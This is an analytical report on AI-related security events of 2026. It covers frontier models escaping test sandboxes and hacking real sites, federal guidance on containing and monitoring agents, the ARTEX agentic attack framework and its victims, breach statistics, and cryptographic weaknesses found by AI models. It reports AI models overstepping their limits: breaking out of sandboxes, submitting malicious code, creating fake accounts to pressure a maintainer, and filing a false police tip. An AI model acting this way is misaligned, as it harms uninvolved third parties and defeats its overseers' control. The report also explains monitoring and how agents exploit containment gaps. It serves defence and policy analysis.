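Developers can limit the number of requests from each account, verify customers' identities or hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is useful training material. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers. Account limits are easy to avoid, since a company that needs a million answers could use 10,000 accounts and request only 100 answers through each. To detect this, the developer has to look for similar questions across many accounts.

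Agencies can help by passing signs of a distillation campaign from one developer to the others. But companies may hesitate to share such evidence because the 2015 information-sharing law does not mention distillation.

### Models that got out of their tests

The developers' own models were a second problem. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes. Two senators wrote in a letter that there may have been "tens of thousands" that OpenAI's staff had failed to detect for months. Estimates this far apart suggest that the companies could not reliably reconstruct what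 their models had done.

Developers often test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into practice computers in an isolated environment, or sandbox. They may reduce the model's safeguards first, because testers learn little about its skill if it refuses to attack. If the sandbox has an unintended route to the internet, a capable model that has been given tools and told to attack could reach computers outside the test.

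### The October guidance

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices are meant especially for tests of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

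| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

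The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. One example would be an agent that a company tells to attack a practice server, but that finds a way out and attacks a hospital instead. If the agent attacked the hospital because of hidden instructions on a web page, the agencies would count the action as instructed and treat it as a different problem.

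Near-misses also count as control incidents, such as an agent discovering a working password for an outside system but not using it. In its press release, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance also includes those that affect nobody outside the company. The broader definition is more useful because it helps a company fix a weakness before it harms anyone outside.

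The technical advice is to use several layers of protection. A company following it would test the hospital agent on machines used only once, and give the agent only the access the task required. The instructions would state which servers the agent could attack. Any internet connection would go through a monitored gateway, preferably one that allowed only approved addresses. If the agent tried to reach another address, automatic controls would block the connection or end the test.

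NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in these defences. The agencies also say companies should restrict communication between agents, and look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Before relying on the controls, companies should have both people and AI systems try to defeat them.

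Monitoring is harder because agents produce so much activity. If a company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and a person needed ten minutes to review each, a day's reviews would take about 16,700 hours and require more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies now use other AI systems for much of this work.

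According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain models under test. An AI monitor may make the same mistake about an action as the agent it is watching, especially if both are versions of the same model. A gateway can block every unapproved address without assessing the agent's purpose. People can then review a random sample of sessions and everything the gateway blocked, which is far less work than reviewing 100,000 sessions.

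The agencies also want companies to have shutdown policies that set out when to take a model or test offline. Executives should be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Otherwise an engineer might have to decide alone whether to interrupt an expensive training run. But executives have their own reasons to restart quickly, so their involvement mostly clarifies who is responsible.

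Independent auditors could provide a check on those decisions, but critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. Painter told Congress that METR had investigated an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, at OpenAI's invitation. METR could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements covered other parts of its work. Such agreements can prevent the public from learning about serious problems that auditors find.

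The guidance asks companies to score the severity of incidents, but the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Without a common scale, one company could call an escape minor while another called a similar one serious. NIST was working on related gaps. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, with plans to update NIST's general incident response guidelines and explore new resources for model developers.

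### What developers changed

The largest developers began tightening their tests before the guidance came out. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reported that OpenAI's frontier training now ran without live internet access and that its strongest models continually tested the containment. A central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

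OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

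Several of these measures match the agencies' advice, but some came before it, so the advice cannot have caused them. The incidents and the attention they drew are a more likely cause. Cutting off internet access is the simplest change to explain and one of the most effective, because it removes the route instead of relying on the model to avoid it. But developers who test an agent only on imitation websites may learn less about how it will behave on the real web.

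Less is known about smaller developers. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of companies that have adopted the ten practices. Companies with less money or public attention may have done much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Testing in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the NCSC is part of GCHQ. This separates model testing from intelligence work more clearly than in the United States, where the NSA takes part in both. Officials on the two sides still have to work together, as they did when the signals intelligence agencies got access to Mythos through the institute.

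A model also escaped during one of the institute's own tests. In July 2026, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Government testers can therefore make the same kind of mistake as developers, and the American guidance would be just as relevant to them, since it is written for organisations that evaluate models as well as those that train them.

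The institute then replayed the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is a reason not to rely too much on the American advice to give agents clear instructions, although it doesn't test that advice directly, since telling a model that a person is real is different from forbidding it to attack them. The result also strengthens the case for a gateway that works whatever the model does.

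### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models adequately against cyberattacks.

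By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. It planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these escapes. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the tests because the Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never meant to test its model in the real world. If the Commission accepted that, the Act would cover a developer that deliberately tested a model on the open internet but might not cover one whose sandbox had failed.

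### Voluntary practices and mandatory standards

Three days before the American guidance came out, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking for CAISSI to lead work on measurable standards for AI security, including the security of the environments where companies train and test models. They also asked for CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to become federal testing sites, and for universities and other qualified outsiders to be able to evaluate models, Johnson reported.

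The October guidance covers part of this by describing how to secure a test environment, but it sets no pass mark, and nobody has to show that they follow it. Even the standards the senators asked for would bind companies only if a law, a regulator or a contract required compliance.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the advice voluntary for now. The agencies could publish it within months of the incidents, whereas Congress would have taken much longer to pass a law. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details of good practice, so a detailed rule written in October 2026 could soon require outdated measures. Companies may also be more open with agencies that cannot punish them, as with CISA's 2025 playbook.

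Voluntary advice works less well when a company's risks mostly harm others. The organisations that the models hacked had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer that spends weeks improving its sandbox also loses time to any competitor that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic made expensive changes anyway, but only after their failures had become a public scandal, and regular inspection would be a better way to prompt such changes.

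Incident reporting would be a sensible first subject for binding rules, because a company can notify the victim and the government even while experts disagree about how to contain an agent. After Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A reporting deadline would have applied only once Anthropic had noticed the tip, so the rule would also need to require companies to keep and review records of what their agents do.

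## Joint government warnings and the rise in AI-run attacks, 2026

Criminals and state hackers were using AI agents to attack people while developers worked to stop their models from accidentally attacking outsiders. In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that AI was about to transform cyberattacks. By December, British, Canadian and American agencies were reporting attackers who used AI agents to automate their work.

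### The June forecast

Six officials signed the Five Eyes' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. Four led the cyber centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The two American signatories were Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, and David Imbordino, who ran the NSA's cybersecurity directorate.

They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that AI was already making attacks easier for people with little skill.

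This forecast would be hard to prove wrong because the officials did not say how many months they meant or how anyone would recognise the transformation. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would be broadly available within the year. That prediction would be easier to check, but it is more specific than anything in the statement.

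The officials also cited no incidents, statistics or test results to support their warning. CyberScoop noted that they cited no classified sources either, though outside experts had been making similar arguments for months. Open models had been about six to eight months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, abilities that Anthropic restricted in April could have spread widely by the end of the year. The agencies may have had better evidence that they kept secret, but the company leaders they were addressing had to trust the warning without seeing it.

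The officials recommended five actions and acknowledged that none was new. The table compares these actions with findings from the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November alert about an AI attack tool.

| Recommended in June | Reported by the FBI in November |
|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary access and internet connections | Attacks through supplier portals, staff apps and other neglected systems |
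| Install patches faster | Attacks through flaws in web applications |
| Deal with unsupported old systems | Attacks through legacy services |
| Strengthen controls on identity and access | Use of weak administrator passwords and leaked credentials |
| Rehearse the response to incidents | Intruders with privileged access in under three hours |

The advice fits the later attacks well, except perhaps on patching. Many of the weaknesses described in the FBI's alert were mistakes in organisations' own websites or settings, which a supplier's patch would not fix.

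### How an agentic offensive framework works

An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents carry out stages of a cyberattack automatically. Such frameworks were originally meant for red teams, security staff who attack an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses. According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released one such framework, ARTEX, on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August.

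ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to an outside model, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and types a goal in ordinary language. Several specialised agents then turn the goal into commands, run them and use the results to choose what to try next.

Suppose AI agents are trying to steal an insurance company's customer records. One agent lists everything the company has on the internet, including an old portal for suppliers. Another finds an administrator's password in the code that the portal sends to every visitor's browser. The agents try the password elsewhere and get into a cloud account, where they find and copy the customer database. A skilled person could do all of this, but would have to read each result before deciding on the next step.

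The FBI reported that attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. In another campaign, they compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts.

Ordinary defences still stopped some of these attacks. The FBI said security software blocked attempts to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. The AI agents had also searched for Windows machines that lacked one such product, so protecting only some machines may leave an intruder an easy route.

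ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for other people's crimes, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. By then others had copied it, and a commercial version was available. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet. This count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because it may include consoles that belong to legitimate testers and it excludes those hidden behind firewalls.

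Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable, and the FBI reported that they had no observable safeguards when an attacker presented the work as penetration testing. Restricting models such as Mythos would therefore not have prevented most of these attacks.

### Britain's "marked rise"

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency called it "a marked rise" but gave no count. The increase could have been from two cases to ten or from 200 to 1,000.

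The NCSC wrote that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used agentic offensive frameworks. These reports are better evidence of AI's involvement than a general increase in attacks would be. It is unclear how many of them the agency confirmed from technical evidence and how many it based only on the victim's account.

Some of the rise may also be due to security staff getting better at recognizing these attacks. The frameworks produce a lot of conspicuous traffic, and staff who had read about ARTEX in October knew what to look for. But the NCSC would miss attackers who used quieter tools, and it warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect.

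Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to the number of flaws suppliers were fixing. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

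That could be true alongside a marked rise since September, though the two seem to conflict. The NCSC found that attackers with AI agents were using old kinds of weakness, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces between programs. They did not need the new flaws that AI models were finding in widely used software. Garrity's figures support this, since attackers had used very few AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

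### Japan's 830 breach reports

Japan published much better data. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The table gives figures from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) for reports of unauthorised access, and daily averages calculated from those figures.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
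|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily average in October was five times September's. The 2,094 reports since April were already well above the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, a figure Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) took from Kyodo News. The cumulative number of people affected was about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because people affected by more than one breach are counted each time.

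These are counts of reports, which can differ greatly from the number of attacks. If an attacker breaks into a contractor that holds data for many companies, the contractor and its clients may all file reports. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

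Attacks on such shared services were becoming more common. MM Research Institute, a private firm, counted 52 breaches at cloud service providers for businesses in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. A few such attacks could explain part of October's jump. The commission's figures are preliminary and leave out reports from government bodies and from sectors that report through other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications, so the true total could be higher.

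The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI. The link to AI comes from commentary such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which reported that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools but gave no number or named source. The timing fits, since ARTEX was spreading in the same months. Japan has the best count of breaches from that autumn, but its evidence that AI caused them is weaker than other countries'.

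The Japanese government promised on 30 October to put together emergency countermeasures quickly.

### The American alerts

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, dated 30 November 2026, reported "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Canada's cyber centre contributed to the alert.

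CISA had responded to these incidents itself and named five frameworks it had seen attackers use, so it probably had direct evidence of AI's involvement. But it published none of that evidence, and "numerous" could mean a dozen incidents or several hundred. It also did not name the federal agencies or describe what the intruders took.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. It described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. The FBI did not say how many victims or attacks there were. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), it also did not name the agencies targeted or the people responsible, and it announced no arrests.

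The FBI did publish about 100 internet addresses connected with the attacks and a description of how to recognise AI agents. It drew on its own investigations and on reports from others. Some of the signs are much stronger evidence than others:

- **Attackers' own servers.** The November alert drew on an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, which is the best evidence that they used AI.
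- **Names.** A program that contacts a website usually identifies itself, and some ARTEX traffic includes the word "artex". An attacker can easily change or fake this.
- **Behaviour.** Agents correct failed requests quickly and use new passwords as soon as they find them. A conventional script can do some of this too, so speed alone does not establish that an attacker used AI.

The American and British reports cannot be added together because CISA and the FBI may have worked on the same incidents, and the agencies give different starting dates. In its November alert, the FBI traced ARTEX attacks back to August. The NCSC saw a rise from September, and in December the FBI warned of campaigns since October. The FBI's two dates do not conflict, because it wrote "at least" before both, but they do not show how quickly the attacks increased.

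### Familiar methods at greater speed

CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, try more organisations and explore more ways into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC reached the same conclusion and added that the frameworks were cheap to run.

Even so, attackers using the same techniques can cause far more breaches. Suppose a company has 50 little-known systems on the internet, and each has a 1% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker knows how to use. An attacker with time to examine only five of them has this chance of finding a way in:

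1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If AI agents examine all 50, the chance is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

If the agents can also cover ten such companies in the time a person needs for one, the attacker can expect to find a way into about four companies instead of 0.05, roughly 80 times as many, without any new technique. The example exaggerates the gain because it assumes that the weaknesses are independent and that nobody notices the agents. But it shows why a company that has been safe for years despite a forgotten server may not stay safe much longer.

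The frameworks change what an unskilled person can do. The FBI reported that people with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX to run complex operations against several targets at once. The NCSC wrote that the tools offered nothing beyond what a "typical threat actor" could already get. Both findings can be true if the NCSC meant experienced attackers, but organisations that only unskilled people would bother to attack are now at greater risk.

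The FBI also found that AI agents can quickly combine several minor mistakes to take control of a system. This is a problem for organisations that fix their most severe flaws first, because each mistake may look harmless by itself. CISA's alert refers organisations to Directive 26-04 for deciding what to patch, but that method rates flaws one at a time, and a password left in a web page would not normally have a CVE number. The FBI advised organisations to look for the routes that lead to critical systems and close those first.

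### The forecast after five months

The Five Eyes leaders were right that attackers would soon use AI much more. ARTEX appeared within about six weeks of their statement, and by the autumn attackers were using it against governments and companies on several continents.

They were less accurate about the cause. Their statement focused on frontier models, but the autumn attacks relied largely on cheap models and freely available software. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment was more accurate. It forecast more attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 as AI made known flaws easier to exploit, but it did not anticipate how often attackers would use misconfigured systems and leaked passwords.

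It is still impossible to judge whether AI has "fundamentally" transformed cyberattacks. No agency has published a count of attacks involving AI for both the first half of 2026 and the autumn, and the agencies were telling organisations that established defences would stop nearly all the attacks they had seen. That could soon change. In early December, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

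### CISA's advice on defence

CISA's first recommendation was to reduce the number of systems reachable from the internet. If the company in the example disconnected half of its 50 systems, the agents' chance of finding a way in would fall from about 40% to 22%. CISA also recommended prompt patching and a login method that a fake website cannot capture. Organisations should divide their networks into separate parts and give each account only the access it needs, to limit the damage if an intruder still gets in.

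An intruder who controls a server can erase the logs on it. CISA therefore wants organisations to send their logs to a separate, protected system. Staff should watch those logs for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing connections, because AI agents may contact outside services while they break in or steal data.

Speed can make AI agents easier to detect, because an agent that sends hundreds of requests to a website in quick succession is much more conspicuous than an intruder who works slowly. But defenders may struggle to react in time. If an attacker needs less than three hours to gain privileged access, an alert sent at 2 a.m. is of little use to staff who read it at 9 a.m.

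CISA advises organisations to make decisions before an attack. An organisation should choose who has authority to contain an intrusion, and approve and test the measures that person can take, such as disconnecting a server. It should rehearse its response to several kinds of attack, including stolen identities and leaked passwords. Staff should also practise saving a computer's memory and disk contents, so that they don't accidentally destroy evidence when they are rushed.

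Five days later, the FBI went further and advised organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with people reviewing these actions afterwards. This would stop an intruder faster than phoning an authorised manager, but most alerts about rare attacks are false. A hospital that isolated a server after every burst of traffic might do itself more harm than an attacker would.

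A sensible compromise is to automate measures that staff can easily reverse, such as ending a login session, and require stronger evidence before disconnecting anything essential. A burst of requests followed by a disabled security tool would be stronger evidence than either alone. Organisations should probably not leave such decisions entirely to AI yet. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who helped write its November post, had warned that ideas for autonomous AI defences were not mature enough to rely on. He expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

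The FBI also addressed hidden instructions, a risk organisations take on when they adopt AI themselves. It advised that any AI tool that reads outside material, such as invoices or customer messages, should be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

### How agencies make a joint warning

Agencies do not publish their drafting procedures, but their publications show several ways of working together. One or two agencies usually lead the writing of detailed guidance, while others contribute to it or endorse it. For the June statement, six leaders signed a single text, which each country could publish for its own audience. The versions on Canada's and Australia's websites have the same wording. Sometimes an agency writes a shorter version of a joint report, as Britain's NCSC did with the Five Eyes guide to AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes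 Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

Agencies cooperated more loosely on CISA's November alert. Canada contributed to it, but CISA signed it alone and linked to separate notices from the FBI, Canada's centre and Britain's NCSC, as well as blog posts by Google and Microsoft. This probably let each agency publish when it was ready, but it also left security teams with six or more documents to read and different lists of tools. CISA and the NCSC both named ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, but only CISA named HexStrike and only the NCSC named Darkmoon.

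A statement that six agency heads must approve is likely to be more general than an alert from one agency. The June statement names no tool or attacker, while the FBI's December warning lists specific internet addresses that a company can search for in its logs. But the joint statement may get the attention of company directors who would never read such a list, because the heads of six agencies are giving the same warning.

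The public sees only part of what the partners exchange. The FBI labeled its November alert "TLP:CLEAR", which under the Traffic Light Protocol means that anyone may share it. Agencies use stricter labels for material that only certain recipients may see. Britain and the United States also share some undisclosed vulnerabilities. In late 2026, US officials briefed Britain on newly found weaknesses in cryptography without making the details public.

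The partners probably also exchange victims' names, samples of malicious code and intelligence about who is behind an attack. Publishing these could embarrass a victim or show attackers how an agency is watching them. The signatories of the June statement called their partnership "deep and transparent", meaning that they are open with each other.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the missing totals. Japan's regulator published monthly breach figures within about two weeks of the last report it counted, without naming any company. CISA and the NCSC could publish similar figures for incidents involving AI, using a shared definition to make them comparable. People could then check the next joint forecast against those figures.

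### The United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Earlier that month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA had accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. Attackers were running ARTEX mainly on Chinese models.

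A channel between two governments could be useful if a model being tested in one country escaped and attacked a hospital in the other. Officials could explain the accident before the other government mistook it for a deliberate attack, and help shut the model down. The channel would be less useful against spying, because a government that had ordered an intrusion would have little reason to admit it.

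Neither government appears to have published important details, such as what counts as an incident, who answers a message and how quickly. It is also unclear whether CISA or its Chinese counterparts are involved in the channel. Five Eyes agencies can exchange technical evidence because they have worked together for decades. American and Chinese officials would have to decide how much to reveal to a rival that might use the information to improve its attacks.

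Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, the two sides could disagree about whether a person must approve each attack or only supervise the system that chooses the targets. The agreement Bessent described concerned military decisions, so it would not cover criminals using AI agents to steal data.

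## Weaknesses in cryptography reported to governments, late 2026

On 2 December 2026, US officials disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography then in use, but did not name the algorithms. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results about lattice cryptography, part of the technology meant to replace much of today's encryption. The timing led many people to confuse the two. Outside experts examined the published results and found no danger to current systems. Very few people outside governments and the companies know what the unpublished weaknesses are.

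### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography has two main uses. It lets two computers agree on a secret key even when someone is listening to everything they send, and it lets a computer sign data so that others can check where the data came from. A bank's website uses key agreement to hide a customer's password and signatures to prove that the site belongs to the bank. Phones use signatures to reject fake software updates.

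Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key. Security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used system, the calculation is multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. Typical RSA numbers have more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation that allows shorter keys.

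Nobody has proved that reversing these calculations is hard. People trust them because mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a fast enough method. A large quantum computer could reverse both, so NIST, the US standards agency, published three post-quantum standards in 2024 that use other mathematics.

### Why an algorithm cannot be patched

A software flaw is usually a mistake in one program, and a patch can correct it without changing how the program communicates with others. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, even correctly written ones, and the lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm.

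Changing an encryption algorithm requires updating both ends of a connection. If a bank switched its website to a new algorithm and dropped the old one, customers with older phones could no longer log in, so the bank has to support both for a while. Some devices have the algorithm built into a chip and need new hardware. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* describes a typical change of algorithm as slow, costly and disruptive. *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025) reports that the US government expected to spend $7.1 billion on the switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, not counting national security systems.

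A new algorithm also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment on sale today might be impossible to secure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

### Anthropic's published lattice results

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on it being hard to find particular points when the grid is described in an unhelpful way. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make calculations more efficient. Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

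Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its review, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day. The review concluded that the new attack needs far more computation against NIST's standards than previously known attacks, which were themselves far beyond practical reach. The new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions.

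The result still matters because of how the attack's cost grows. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a lattice of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 1,000 + (log₂ n)². These formulas are invented, but they show the effect:

| Lattice size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁶⁴ steps |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps | 2¹¹²¹ steps |

The new attack is useless at the smaller size but much faster at the larger one. NIST's standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more components of that size, so they do not grow in the way that helps the attack most. However, CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, and did not know whether the improvements would reduce the computing resources it needs in practice.

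CIRG recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised organisations to use the highest security level each application could support and to consider combining algorithms based on different mathematics. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives.

Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each. These disclosures would be useful because a failed attack is reassuring only if the company put substantial effort into it.

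NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

### The unpublished weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in current cryptography while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They gave no dates for the discoveries or the reports.

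On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director publicly announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under the NSA's own rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA also told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which are common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

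Eight technology companies supported the faster switch that day, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the two that made the discoveries. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the calmer joint statement. Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack is possible but only a few governments could afford it.

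Britain's response on 3 December supports that reading. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. He expected it to remain "the domain of national security" and not become useful to criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

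The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said the deadline was not optional. He said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. That figure does not measure how many organisations have also replaced their digital signatures.

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is a stronger sign of concern than anything in their statement. But AI companies are attractive targets for foreign governments and can change their systems faster than most hospitals can, so their timetable would not suit everyone.

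### What the companies and agencies withheld

The companies are not publishing their methods, and neither they nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms or disclosed how much computation an attack would take. NIST did not provide these details on 3 December either. Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence appeared to concern only the published lattice results. NIST is preparing an earlier timetable for retiring older algorithms, which may eventually reveal more.

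Others have tried to work out the answer, and Soghoian collected several of their statements. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

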